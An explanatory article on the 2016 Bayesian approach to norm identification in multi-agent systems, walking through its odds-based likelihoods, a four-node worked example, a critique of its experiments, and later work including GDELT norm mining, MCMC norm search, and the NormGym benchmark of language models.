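# A Bayesian approach to norm identification (Cranefield, Meneguzzi, Oren and Savarimuthu, 2016)

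## The problem of learning unstated norms, and the 2016 model

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* is a 2016 paper about how a newcomer to a group can work out the group's unstated rules by watching its members, a task called norm identification. Stephen Cranefield and Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu of the University of Otago in New Zealand wrote it with Nir Oren of the University of Aberdeen and Felipe Meneguzzi, then at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil. It appeared at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The paper is part of research on multi-agent systems, in which many autonomous agents, usually computer programs, act in a shared environment. In this field, a norm is an obligation or prohibition that a group expects its members to follow but that they can violate.

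Unstated norms are hard to learn because people are able to violate them. A newcomer can discover that a door is locked by trying the handle. But the door to a room that everyone avoids out of courtesy opens like any other, so the newcomer can learn the rule only from how other people behave.

In early work on agent societies, human designers mostly wrote the norms while building the system. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, contrast this with open systems, where no central authority imposes norms and an agent has to find them through experience and observation. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu et al., 2013) gives the example of a new resident of the virtual world Second Life who visits a park and wants a drink. She does not know whether she may carry it everywhere in the park or what to do with the empty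 cup, and she cannot be sure that the next park has the same rules.

A newcomer cannot always learn a society's norms by asking its members. Cranefield and colleagues mention several obstacles, including limited bandwidth, lack of a shared vocabulary, and norms that are implicit or keep changing. A malicious agent could also lie about whether a norm exists, as Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2015) point out in a two-page abstract of the same work.

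The newcomer can still see what members do and how they react to one another. A sanctioning signal is a visible act of disapproval or punishment directed at an agent. An onlooker can recognise an angry gesture without hearing the argument, or see a police officer writing out a notice without learning the offence. So the signal shows that somebody disapproved, but not which norm, if any, the agent broke. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, note that people often sanction through silence, avoidance or exclusion, which carry even less information.

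Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test current AI models on this problem in *NormGym*. They compare it to a care robot's first day in a home with its own customs about where to walk and how to queue for snacks. They put language models into simulated communities, each with one hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. The best model, Claude Opus 5, finished its task without a violation in 55.3% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its difficulty lay in identifying the norm. The models learned mainly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others comply. The 2016 model uses the evidence that these systems neglected, namely other agents' ordinary behaviour and the sanctions those agents receive. Methods before it had relied mainly on either sanctions or compliance, and Cranefield and colleagues set out to use both.

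### States, plans and candidate norms

The model reduces the environment to a graph in which each node is a state and each edge is an action that takes an agent from one state to another. A plan is a path through the graph, a sequence of states from the agent's start to its goal. Oren and Meneguzzi give the example of a traveller going from Aberdeen to Paris who is prohibited from passing through London, in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020, first presented in 2013). The cities are nodes and an itinerary is a plan. The traveller can still buy a ticket via London, but doing so violates the norm.

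The observer knows each agent's start and goal, and every plan that could connect them. Cranefield and colleagues suggest several ways it could know this. All the agents may share one library of plans, or the possible plans may be public, like a bus timetable. The observer may have a separate program that recognises plans from actions. Otherwise, it can assume that other agents are like itself. Oren and Meneguzzi defend the assumption by separating physical facts from social ones. For example, every driver may know the routes and the potholes, while only some know where the police enforce the speed limit.

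The model has six types of norm. Each is a constraint on paths, written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens next, eventually or never. In the table's examples, the nodes are hospital rooms.

| Norm type | Example | Step at which a violation counts |
|---|---|---|
| eventually(n) | Every visitor must call at reception at some point. | The last step, if the path never reached n |
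| never(n) | Nobody may enter the medicine store. | Each arrival at n |
| next(m, n) | From the isolation room, go straight to the wash basin. | The step after m, if it leads anywhere but n |
| not next(m, n) | From the laundry, do not go straight to the dining room. | The step after m, if it leads to n |
| eventually(m, n) | Anyone who visits the equipment store must later pass the returns desk. | The last step, if n never followed m |
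| never(m, n) | Anyone who has been in the garden must stay out of the operating theatre afterwards. | Each arrival at n after m |

The column on violations matters because the model compares when a norm is violated with when a sanction occurs. A person who walks into the medicine store violates a norm on arrival, whereas one who skips reception has not yet violated anything halfway through the visit.

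Each way of filling these six forms with node labels yields a candidate norm, whose odds the observer computes. Candidates of the next and not next types also need an edge from m to n. The observer has to fix this finite list and the plans in advance, though later work relaxed both requirements. Each hypothesis is that exactly one norm holds, although a real group may have many. Cranefield and colleagues regard this as a reasonable first stage, since the norms with the highest individual odds are a natural starting point for building sets of norms.

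### Why the model uses odds

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after an observation D:

p(H | D) = p(H) × p(D | H) / p(D)

The prior, p(H), is the probability of H before the observation D. The likelihood, p(D | H), is the probability of D if H is true. Bayesian updating repeats the calculation for each new observation, using the previous result as the prior.

The difficulty is in computing p(D), the probability of the observation under all hypotheses together. The usual method is to add up p(H) × p(D | H) over a complete list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Candidate norms do not form such a list, because several can hold at once. For example, if an agent can get from a to d only through b or through c, a norm against going from a to b has the same effect as a norm that requires going from a to c. An observer who divided a single total probability between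 these two norms would wrongly treat them as mutually exclusive.

Cranefield and colleagues avoid p(D) by working with odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another. They compare every candidate with the null hypothesis, which is that there are no norms. Dividing one Bayes formula by the other makes p(D) cancel:

new odds of n = old odds of n × p(D | n) / p(D | no norms)

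An observation that is twice as likely under the candidate as under the null hypothesis doubles the candidate's odds, regardless of the other candidates. A medical example in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) shows how such ratios multiply. The odds that a random person has Marfan's syndrome, a rare disease of connective tissue, are about 1 to 15,000. Certain eye problems are ten times as common among people with the disease, and an unusually long grip around the wrist is nine times as common. Having both signs multiplies the odds by 90, to about 6 to 1,000. This calculation is valid only if the signs are independent both among people who have the disease and among those who don't. The norm observer's calculation requires the same conditional independence between trips.

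In the 2016 experiments, every candidate starts at odds of 0.5. The exact figure matters little, because the observer wants to rank the candidates and a common starting value does not change their order. Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, start at 1 for the same reason. In practice, the programs add logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying odds and handles very large and very small numbers better.

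A candidate norm with odds of 100 has become a hundred times as probable as the absence of all norms. It may still be unlikely to be right, because another candidate may have odds of 10,000.

### The likelihood of signals and the likelihood of plans

The observer splits each observation into the path an agent took and the steps at which a sanctioning signal occurred. It computes a likelihood for each part and uses both to update the odds.

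Three fixed probabilities govern the signals. The chance that somebody notices a violation is p_obs, and the chance that a noticed violation draws a sanction is p_sanc. At any step there is also a small chance, p_pun, of a punishment unrelated to norms, which another agent might inflict out of malice or because of a private dislike. The observer cannot tell such a punishment from a genuine sanction. In the experiments p_obs and p_sanc are both 0.99 and p_pun is 0.01, which gives these likelihoods for a single step:

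| | Signal | No signal |
|---|---|---|
| The step violates the candidate norm | p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc = 0.980 | (1 − p_pun) × (1 − p_obs × p_sanc) = 0.0197 |
| The step does not violate it | p_pun = 0.01 | 1 − p_pun = 0.99 |

The top left entry adds the probabilities of the two ways a violator can attract a signal: an unrelated punishment or, failing that, a violation that somebody notices and sanctions. The likelihood for a whole path is the product of the likelihoods for its steps. Under the null hypothesis no step violates a norm, so the bottom row applies to every step.

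For the path itself, the observer needs a theory of how agents choose plans. In the model, an agent first lists all the plans for its goal. It then decides to comply with the norm with probability p_comp, the compliance rate. A compliant agent discards the plans that violate the norm and chooses at random among the rest. Any other agent chooses at random among all the plans, so it may still pick one that doesn't violate the norm. The choice can be weighted so that easier or more popular plans are chosen more often, although the paper gives all plans equal weight. Cranefield and colleagues present this as a simple way to compute likelihoods and do not claim that real agents decide this way.

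With W for the total weight of a set of plans, the likelihood of an observed path under candidate n is:

p_comp × W(compliant plans that contain the path) / W(all compliant plans)
+ (1 − p_comp) × W(plans that contain the path) / W(all plans)

The formula includes only plans for the agent's goal. These plans need only "contain the path", so the observer may see just part of a longer journey, as long as that part has no gaps. If no compliant plan exists, the first term becomes zero, because a compliant agent would have given up its goal. If the observer knows of no plan for the goal, its picture of the agent must be wrong, so it skips the plan-based update for that observation.

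The plan formula gives the probability of the path, and the signal table gives the probability of the signals once the path is known, so multiplying the two likelihoods does not count any evidence twice.

### A worked example on four nodes

In the same small graph, an agent travels from a to d through either b or c, so it has two plans of equal weight, a–b–d and a–c–d. The candidate norm is "never b", the compliance rate is 0.99, and the other settings are as above.

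Suppose first that the agent goes through c and nobody reacts. If "never b" holds, a compliant agent has only this plan, and a non-compliant one picks it half the time, so the plan likelihood is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995. With no norms it is 0.5, so the ratio is 1.99. No step violates "never b", so the silence is equally likely under both hypotheses and contributes a factor of 1. The odds rise from 0.5 to 0.995.

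Now suppose the agent goes through b. Under "never b", only a non-compliant agent would do this, so the plan likelihood is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. With no norms it is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.01. If a signal follows the arrival at b, the signal ratio is 0.980 / 0.01, or about 98.0. If nothing follows, it is 0.0197 / 0.99, or about 0.02.

| Trip | Factor from signals | Factor from plan | Combined, 0.99 compliance | Combined, 0.7 compliance |
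|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through c, no signal | 1 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| Through b, signal at b | 98.0 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 29.4 |
| Through b, no signal | 0.0199 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.006 |

(The factor from the plan is for 0.99 compliance. At 0.7 it becomes 1.7 for the trip through c and 0.3 for a trip through b.)

In the middle row, the odds of "never b" fall slightly even though an agent enters b and is punished on the spot. This is because the trip involves one rare event under either hypothesis. Either the norm holds and the observer has come across an agent that disregards norms, a one-in-a-hundred event, or there are no norms and it has seen an equally rare unrelated punishment. At a compliance rate of 0.7, norm-breakers are common but unrelated punishments are still rare, so the same trip multiplies the odds by 29.

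The factor from the plan is exactly 1 − p_comp whenever a complete trip violates the candidate norm, however many other plans exist. With a signal factor of 98.0, a sanctioned violation therefore raises the odds only if more than about 1.02% of agents disregard the norm, which is almost the same as the 1% rate of unrelated punishment. So sanctions are positive evidence in groups where people break norms noticeably more often than they punish each other for unrelated reasons.

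The signal still matters at 0.99 compliance. Without it, the trip through b would have multiplied the odds by 0.0002, so the signal makes a difference of a factor of about 4,900. It offsets the evidence against the norm that a visible violation would otherwise provide. Ten trips through c raise the odds from 0.5 to about 487, and a single unpunished trip through b lowers them to about 0.1. The absence of a sanction lowers the odds so much because the settings make enforcement nearly certain. If only a quarter of violations drew a sanction, its absence would contribute a factor of 0.75 instead of 0.02.

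The steady gain from trips through c depends on the assumption that the observer knows the plans and their weights. Suppose c is the better road, and agents with no norms would take it nine times out of ten. An observer who knows this gets a likelihood of 0.999 under "never b" and 0.9 under the null hypothesis, so each trip through c multiplies the odds by only 1.11. An observer who wrongly believes the two roads are equally attractive keeps multiplying the odds by 1.99, and soon becomes confident of a norm that nobody holds. The same would happen if a landslide had closed the road through b without the observer's knowledge.

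Some candidate norms remain tied even when every assumption is correct. For example, "never b" and "after a, next c" both leave a–c–d as the only compliant plan for a trip from a to d, so their plan likelihoods are equal. A trip through b violates both norms at the same step, the arrival at b, so their signal likelihoods are also equal. No number of trips from a to d, with or without sanctions, can distinguish them.

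"Eventually c" also permits only a–c–d, and trips through c multiply its odds by the same 1.99. But an agent that goes through b violates it only on arriving at d without having visited c. A signal at b therefore multiplies the odds of "never b" and "after a, next c" by 0.98, and those of "eventually c" by 0.0002, because under "eventually c" the signal came without a violation and the violation at d went unpunished. A signal at d reverses these figures. One sanctioned trip thus separates "eventually c" from the other two by a factor of about 4,900. This works only because the model assumes that sanctions follow violations immediately. A group whose members wait until the end of a trip to complain would mislead the observer into preferring "eventually c".

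The observer needs to see a different journey to distinguish "never b" from "after a, next c". An agent that starts at b and goes to d violates "never b" at its first node, and has no compliant plan. If nobody reacts, the odds of "never b" fall by a factor of about 5,000, while the odds of "after a, next c" stay the same because the agent was never at a.

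## What the 2016 experiments found

Cranefield and colleagues tested their learner by having it act on the norms it had inferred and scoring its behaviour. They did not check whether it had found the right formulas, because some candidate norms have the same effect. If the true norm was "never b", a learner that settled on "after a, next c" would fail such a check, even though it would behave perfectly on every trip from a to d. One norm can also contain another. For example, anybody who never enters b also obeys a rule against entering b after e.

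Behavioural precision is the share of the learner's own plan executions that comply with the true norms. Behavioural recall is the share of compliant plans that the learner allows itself to use. Suppose six of a learner's ten plans comply. If it allows itself eight plans, including five of those six, its precision is 5/8 and its recall is 5/6. A learner with low precision often breaks norms, while one with low recall needlessly avoids many compliant plans.

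### Design of the experiments

The environment is a random graph of 35 nodes in which seven norms hold. A simulated agent that knows the norms makes a series of trips. It chooses its plans by the procedure in the model, ignoring the norms with a fixed probability that Cranefield and colleagues call the violation rate, which is 1% in the basic setting. Even at a rate of 100%, the agent does not set out to break norms, so some of its paths comply by chance.

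The learner observes up to 100 trips, along with any sanctions, and updates the odds of every candidate after each one. It then obeys a fixed number of the highest-ranked candidates, even those less likely than the hypothesis of no norms. Cranefield and colleagues call this policy conservative because the learner may avoid things that the group permits. If the learner instead obeyed only candidates with odds above 1, the result would depend on the arbitrary starting odds.

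This set-up favours the learner because the simulated agents choose plans by exactly the rule that the learner's likelihood formula assumes. The experiments therefore don't show how well the learner would perform with agents who prefer some routes for reasons of their own. The one clear mismatch between the simulation and the learner's assumptions is that seven norms hold, while each hypothesis allows for only one. This barely affects the evidence from sanctions, because a signal caused by breaking some other norm looks like an unrelated punishment under both the candidate and the null hypothesis, so it leaves the candidate's odds unchanged.

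### The two earlier methods

Cranefield and colleagues compared their learner with two methods that some of them had developed earlier. One, by Savarimuthu and colleagues, uses data mining and starts from sanctions. In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, the observer looks at the events just before each sanction and searches for recurring sequences. If visitors to a park often drop litter shortly before somebody shouts at them, littering becomes a candidate prohibition. For obligations, the observer looks for a missing event, such as a tip that a scolded customer didn't leave. The observer then asks another agent whether the candidate is a norm.

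This method needs violations to learn from, so an observer that stops seeing sanctions deletes the norm, even if the sanctions stopped because everybody now complies.

Oren and Meneguzzi developed the other method, which relies on compliance. A plan recogniser works out what an agent is trying to achieve, and a planner lists the other ways to achieve it. States that agents always pass through may be obligatory, and states that they always avoid on the alternative routes may be prohibited. The basic version assumes that nobody violates a norm, so if an agent enters a prohibited state even once, the observer permanently rules out that prohibition.

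Their second version tolerates some violations by counting the evidence for and against each norm. It keeps a norm if the ratio of evidence for it to evidence against it exceeds a threshold, and it keeps any prohibition that has no evidence against it. Cranefield and colleagues used this version with a threshold of 0.5, which is lenient by the 2013 definition because a norm can be kept with almost twice as much evidence against it as for it.

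### Scores after 20 observations

The comparison stopped at 20 observed trips. The Bayesian learner scored far higher than both of the other methods at every violation rate:

| Violation rate | Bayesian precision | Bayesian recall | Data mining precision | Data mining recall | Plan recognition, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64.76 | 95.54 | 45.00 | 5.22 | 0 |
| 30% | 67.36 | 85.14 | 5.00 | 0.90 | 0 |
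| 60% | 62.34 | 81.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 56.83 | 74.22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(All scores are percentages. In one passage Cranefield and colleagues give the lowest violation rate as 0.01%, but their settings and results use a probability of 0.01, which is 1%.)

The Bayesian learner retains most of the compliant plans, but between 33% and 43% of its own trips break at least one norm, depending on the violation rate. Its recall falls as violations become more common but remains usable even when the agents it observes ignore the norms entirely.

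*A Bayesian approach to norm identification* reports 50 repetitions, but these averages seem to come from 20. Each run produces a whole number of inferred norms, so an average over 50 runs must be a multiple of 0.02. The data-mining method's average of 7.95 norms at the 1% rate is not a multiple of 0.02. All the averages are multiples of 0.05, as 20 runs would give. The comparison is therefore less precise than 50 runs would make it, but the gaps between the methods are much too large for this to matter.

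The agents with zero precision probably refused to travel at all, rather than breaking a norm on every trip. Cranefield and colleagues explain that the earlier methods restrict the agent so heavily that it rejects compliant plans. The spread of the data-mining scores supports this. At the 1% rate, the data-mining method's precision has a standard deviation of 49.74, almost exactly what results if nine of 20 runs score 100 and the rest score 0. In the nine successful runs, the agent allowed itself only about 12% of the compliant plans on average.

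Cranefield and colleagues attribute these failures to the earlier methods inferring many more norms than theirs. Plan recognition did, with 25 to 27 norms after 20 trips, against 18 for the Bayesian learner. But data mining inferred only about eight at the 1% rate and about 17 at the higher rates, so its problem must be which norms it inferred. At the 1% rate, on average only 0.2 of the 20 trips are by an agent that disregards the norms, so most of the signals are unrelated punishments. A method that treats every signal as evidence of a violation will infer a prohibition on whatever harmless step came before it.

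The 100% rate gives the most informative comparison with data mining. If the learner knows that no agent takes account of norms, it can't infer the norms from the paths that agents choose. Both methods then learn only from sanctions, and the Bayesian one does much better.

Cranefield and colleagues concede that the comparison may also be uneven because the three methods can express different kinds of norm, and the true norms were all of kinds that the Bayesian learner could express. They reply that they scored behaviour rather than formulas. That is fair to a method that finds an equivalent norm in another form, but not to one that cannot express an equivalent at all. They also don't mention the step in which the data-mining observer checks its candidate norms with another agent to remove false ones.

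### Why precision stays near 60%

The scores at earlier points in the same runs show what the Bayesian learner gained from watching:

| Trips observed | Precision, 1% violations | Recall, 1% violations | Precision, 30% violations | Recall, 30% violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.63 | 43.16 | 40.43 | 31.48 |
| 5 | 59.59 | 86.31 | 52.59 | 77.94 |
| 10 | 63.58 | 91.87 | 60.50 | 88.92 |
| 15 | 59.97 | 90.17 | 62.42 | 92.37 |
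| 20 | 64.76 | 95.54 | 67.36 | 85.14 |

At the 1% rate, recall more than doubles but precision hardly changes. The learner stops avoiding harmless plans, but it breaks norms about as often after 20 trips as after one.

Cranefield and colleagues don't compare their learner with an obvious benchmark, an agent that ignores norms. That agent's recall would be 100%, since it rules nothing out, and its precision would equal the share of all plans that happen to comply. They don't report that share, but their scores set a rough limit on it. A learner with a precision of 64.76% and a recall of 95.54% accepts about 1.5 times as many plans as actually comply, so at most about 68% of all plans can comply. If the real share is near that limit, the learner does no better than the agent that ignores norms, but if it is 20%, the learner does much better.

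The shape of the graph may explain the flat precision. Cranefield and Dhiman, who reran this test in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, remark that the graph is "actually a tree", with 1,932 candidate norms. In a tree, only one route joins any two nodes unless the traveller doubles back, so an agent has no choice of plan. The experimental code is public on the GitHub account mir-pucrs, as *Bayesian Norm Detection Experimental Code*.

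This means that the plans the learner observes can lower the odds of a norm but never raise them. If the only plan complies with a candidate norm, agents take it whether or not the norm holds, so the odds stay the same. If the only plan violates the candidate, the trip multiplies the odds by 1 − p_comp, or 0.01 at the 1% rate. A quiet trip through c, which nearly doubled the odds of "never b" in the four-node example, would leave them unchanged on a tree.

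At the 1% rate, sanctions cannot raise the odds either, because a sanctioned violation multiplies them by 0.98. No candidate could then rise above its starting odds of 0.5. The true norms would be tied with every irrelevant candidate that the observed trips had not yet contradicted, and the learner would have to fill its 18 places from these tied candidates. Watching more trips would raise recall by eliminating candidates that ordinary compliant behaviour violates. But nothing would move the true norms above the remaining irrelevant candidates, so precision would stay flat.

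At the 30% rate, a sanctioned violation multiplies the odds by 29, so true norms can rise, and precision increases from about 40 to 67. Cranefield and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but it follows from their formulas and fits both sets of scores.

Some of the seven norms can be left out of the 18 places, because variants of one norm that agents often break can fill several of those places. On a tree where agents travel outward from the root, they can reach a node only through its parent. Every trip that passes through the parent therefore provides the same evidence for "never b", "after b's parent, do not go straight to b" and "after b's parent, never b". The variants forbid little that the original does not, which helps explain how a learner can obey 18 norms and still have a recall of 95%.

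A tree is also about the worst possible test for Oren and Meneguzzi's method, which finds prohibitions by comparing an agent's route with the alternatives. A tree has no alternative routes, so the method has no evidence that agents are avoiding anything. Its second version would still treat every node that no agent was seen entering as prohibited, and every node on the only route as obligatory. Oren and Meneguzzi had already warned that agents may appear to follow an obligation because they have no other choice, and planned to filter out these cases. In an unpublished test on a simulated road network, an earlier version of their program identified the norms when all the drivers complied, but it also produced many false obligations when it was given only a few trips. The method's zeros in the 2016 comparison may therefore reflect the graph and the small number of observations more than a general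 weakness.

### The effect of sanctions, and the 2015 results

Cranefield and colleagues also ran their learner with and without sanctions. At the 1% violation rate, precision started at about 60 with sanctions and 55 without. The effect was larger at 30%, as expected from the factors of 0.98 and 29. Sanctions improved precision but reduced recall. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that unrelated punishments made the learner rule out some harmless plans.

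In their conclusion, Cranefield et al. nevertheless write that sanctions substantially improve recall. The 2015 abstract contains a similar claim, so this one may be left over from the earlier experiments. The 30% experiment is better evidence because it compares the two conditions directly. It suggests that sanctions make the learner more careful but somewhat less free.

The earlier results were also better overall. In the 2015 abstract, Cranefield and colleagues reported compliant behaviour at least 70% of the time in societies with many norms and up to 99% in societies with few, as long as violations were rare. In 2016 they reported about 60% across a range of violation rates. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.95 in 2015, while the 2016 averages for the 1% violation rate give about 0.77.

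The experiments differ in ways that could explain some of this. The 2015 learner obeyed its top ten candidate norms instead of 18, and Cranefield and colleagues later called those results preliminary. The number of norms is a less convincing explanation. When they varied it in 2016, using random subsets of the seven norms and 100 observed trips, precision and recall rose slightly as norms were added, but the error bars overlapped too much to support any conclusion. The 2016 figure of about 60% is the safer estimate of the method's performance because it comes from the fuller evaluation.

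## Later work on learning norms from observation

The 2016 observer needs to know every plan an agent could follow and to have a finite list of candidate norms. It also stays out of the society it watches until it has learned something. Later researchers dropped these restrictions one at a time.

### Without known plans: norms between governments

Murali and colleagues had no library of the plans that governments choose from, so they replaced the plans with a statistical model of which events tend to follow which. Their data came from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports and sorts into 20 broad types, such as consulting, threatening and providing aid. They took events between pairs of governments from June 2018 to June 2019 and linked those that appeared in the same news reports. This gave 513,906 sequences of up to 161 events. A sequence model trained on them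 gives the probability of the next event from all the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. This model serves as the null hypothesis, in place of the random choice among plans.

A candidate norm requires or prohibits one type of event, either always or after some other event. Conditional norms also specify whether they apply to the government that performed the earlier event or to the other government. With 20 event types, this makes 1,640 candidates. Disapproving, rejecting and reducing relations count as sanctions.

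Each candidate norm changes the probabilities in the sequence model. If a government complies with a prohibition on threats, threats have a probability of zero and the probabilities of the other events rise to sum to one. If it complies with an obligation to consult, the probabilities come from a model trained only on sequences that contain a consultation. Murali and colleagues also estimated the rates of compliance and sanctioning separately for each candidate, from the same data, whereas the 2016 experiments fixed one rate for all norms.

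The method ranked 173 candidate norms above the null hypothesis, and all but 16 were obligations. The top one was an obligation to consult the other government. Its log odds were 75,355, an average factor of only about 1.16 per sequence, and governments complied with it 22.5% of the time. The second was an obligation to return a consultation, with 49.7% compliance. The sixth was an obligation for a government that has consulted another to also express an intent to cooperate, with 2.0% compliance.

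A norm that governments break 98% of the time can still have better odds than the null hypothesis, because when the estimated compliance rate is that low, each violation barely reduces the norm's odds. In the four-node example, a violation multiplied the odds by 1 − p_comp, which is 0.98 at 2% compliance.

Murali and colleagues tested whether the top norm's advantage could be due to chance. They used the sequence model to generate 58 artificial datasets, each the same size as the real one, that contained no norm by construction. Adding the obligation to consult improved the fit to the real data but worsened it for all 58 artificial datasets. If the sequence model fully explained the data, a gain as large as the real one would have a probability below 1/58, or about 0.017.

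This result counts against the sequence model, but it does not establish a norm. A model usually fits data it generated better than a fixed rival does, so the 58 failures were predictable. The version with the norm is also more flexible, because it uses separate probabilities for sequences with and without a consultation. It could fit better simply because some pairs of governments talk regularly and others don't. Murali and colleagues had also picked this norm from 1,640 candidates using the same data, and they did not repeat that selection on the artificial datasets.

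Murali and colleagues themselves raise the question of habits, citing the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen's distinction between normal and normative behaviour. Normal behaviour is merely common, while behaviour is normative only if the actors think of it as a norm and social processes account for how it arose. News reports cannot show what officials think, and the only social process visible in them is sanctioning. Murali and colleagues note that sanctions accompanied all the norms they inferred, which gives some reason to regard those norms as real. They call the study a first step that needs input from social scientists.

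The sanctions are weak evidence that governments are obliged to consult each other. They followed only 4,230 of 398,273 violations, or about 1.1%. The method also counts any disapproval in the sequence as a sanction, whatever it was about, so a government that condemned another's election would appear to be punishing a failure to consult. Sanctions would be better evidence if disapproval were more common after violations than after compliance, but Murali and colleagues do not report that comparison. Their evidence fits a common practice of consulting at least as well as it fits an obligation.

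### Without a fixed list of candidates

In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, Cranefield and Dhiman replace the list of candidates with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building norms piece by piece. Half of the time, the grammar produces "no norm". Otherwise it produces an obligation or a prohibition, sometimes with a permission that makes an exception to it. The condition of an obligation can contain further conditions, so there is no limit to the number of possible norms. The probabilities of the choices made in building a norm determine its prior probability. Short and general norms therefore have higher priors than long and specific ones, whereas the 2016 paper gave all candidates the same prior.

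The observer cannot score infinitely many norms, so it explores them with a random search called Markov chain Monte Carlo:

1. It generates a random norm from the grammar.
2. It picks a random part of that norm and regenerates it. For example, "put red blocks in zone 2" might become "put red blocks in zone 3".
3. It compares the two versions by prior and likelihood, correcting for how easily the search moves from one to the other.
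4. It accepts the new version if this ratio is at least 1. Otherwise it accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio, which lets the search escape from dead ends.

After many repetitions of steps 2 to 4, the share of time the search spends on a norm should approach that norm's posterior probability. Cranefield and Dhiman added a discount for norms that explain the observations no better than "no norm" does, to keep the search away from irrelevant rules.

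They first reran the 2016 test. At the 1% violation rate, the search reached a precision of 67.83% and a recall of 89.92%, compared with 64.76% and 95.54% for the original method. The gain in precision means little, because the standard deviation across runs was about 15 points. At the 30% rate, the search was about 7% worse on precision and 5% worse on recall. Precision was near 60% with both methods, which fits the explanation that the tree-shaped graph, rather than the inference method, limits precision.

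The second test used a simulated robot arm that clears five blocks from a workspace, putting each into one of three zones. After a red block goes into zone 1, the next block must go into zone 2, except that square blocks may also go into zone 3. There are no sanctions, so the observer learns only from where the blocks go. With no norm, each zone has a probability of 1/3. When the obligation applies to a block that isn't square, a compliant robot can only choose zone 2, so that move is three times as likely under the norm as without it. If the block is square, a move to either permitted zone is 1.5 times as likely.

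Cranefield and Dhiman varied how often the robot disregarded the norm, from 0% to 55% of runs. At rates up to 25%, the highest-scoring expression was the true norm or an equivalent one. At higher rates, "no norm" sometimes scored better. The observer knew the exact rate, which a real newcomer would not.

Cranefield and Dhiman also measured behaviour, using the norm that the search had visited most often. Precision ranged from 77% to 98% and recall from 88% to 98%. These figures look better than those for the 2016 test partly because the norm applies only some of the time. Every run in which no red block goes into zone 1 complies automatically. They do not report how well a robot that ignored the norm would have scored.

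To check whether the search converged, the researchers ran it ten times from very different starting norms and compared the variation between runs with the variation within each one. The statistic for this comparison should fall towards 1 as the runs converge on the same distribution, but it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. The time the search spends on a norm is therefore not a reliable measure of that norm's probability. The observer can still compare any two norms it has visited, because it can calculate their scores directly. So the observer can use the method to find a good norm, but not yet to decide how confident to be in it.

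### Learners that act on the norms they infer

The agents in the 2016 model choose at random among permitted plans. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) instead models agents with interests of their own, and the learners live among the agents they watch. The agents collect apples in a simulated world, where apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty and cleaning the river takes effort. Possible norms include staying away from apples in someone else's territory, cleaning the river when it is more than 30% dirty, and giving the cleaner apples in return.

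Each learner assumes that all the others share one set of norms and pursue their own rewards while following it. It calculates how valuable each action would be to an agent with and without a given norm, and assumes that agents choose more valuable actions more often. If an agent walks past ripe apples on a neighbour's land, the learner treats this as evidence that the agent respects property, because an agent that only wanted apples would probably have taken them. This addresses a weakness of the 2016 model, in which an observer who misjudges the appeal of two roads becomes confident of a norm that nobody holds. However, the learner now has to be right about what the other agents want.

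The 68 candidate norms can form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets. Like the 2016 observer, the learner avoids comparing these sets by updating each norm as though it were the only one. It therefore cannot detect when one norm already explains the evidence for another. For example, an agent that cleans the river whenever it is more than 30% dirty also cleans it whenever it is more than 40% dirty, so the learner may adopt both rules.

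In the main experiment, a learner spent 300 steps among three experienced agents who practised five norms. It acquired 83% of the norms on average, but only 32% of those it adopted were real. These figures count norms, so they are not comparable with the behavioural scores. Some of the false norms came from side effects. For example, the cleaners' work kept the river from ever being more than 55% dirty, so learners inferred that moving around was forbidden above that level. Learners also tended to conclude that there was no obligation to pay the cleaner, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

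The assumption of shared norms matters most when several agents are learning. Once a learner believes in a norm, it obeys, and its obedience becomes evidence for the next newcomer. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this with six agents that died in turn and were replaced by inexperienced ones. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations faded even when agents lived for 600. The obligations applied to particular roles, so a newcomer often had just one agent to learn from. Agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps, and could stop halfway through fulfilling an obligation.

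Norms even appeared in groups that started without any. Three uncertain learners tried out possible norms, took each other's behaviour as evidence, and eventually agreed on some of them. Many of these norms served no purpose. The experiment involved no sanctions, but the agents had a built-in motive to obey whatever norms they believed in. It shows how a coincidence can become a norm if enough agents mistake it for one and obey it.

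### Language models among strangers

All these learners depend on a formal language that somebody designed for the norms. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) proposed using language models instead, so that an agent could recognise a telling-off as a sanction and infer the norm behind it. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested how well five models reason about norms in stories, and found that they did better with text than with images. But a model can answer questions about familiar norms from its training data, without having to discover those norms.

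NormGym rules out this shortcut with 50 arbitrary norms. In one community, agents may move only on even-numbered turns. In another, they must queue in a zigzag. The newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café among scripted agents, at least one of which ignores the norm. Every violation immediately puts a red cross on the offender for all to see. The newcomer then has to complete new tasks using its final belief about the norm. Li and colleagues designed these tasks so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. "Joint success" means finishing the task without a single violation:

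| | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
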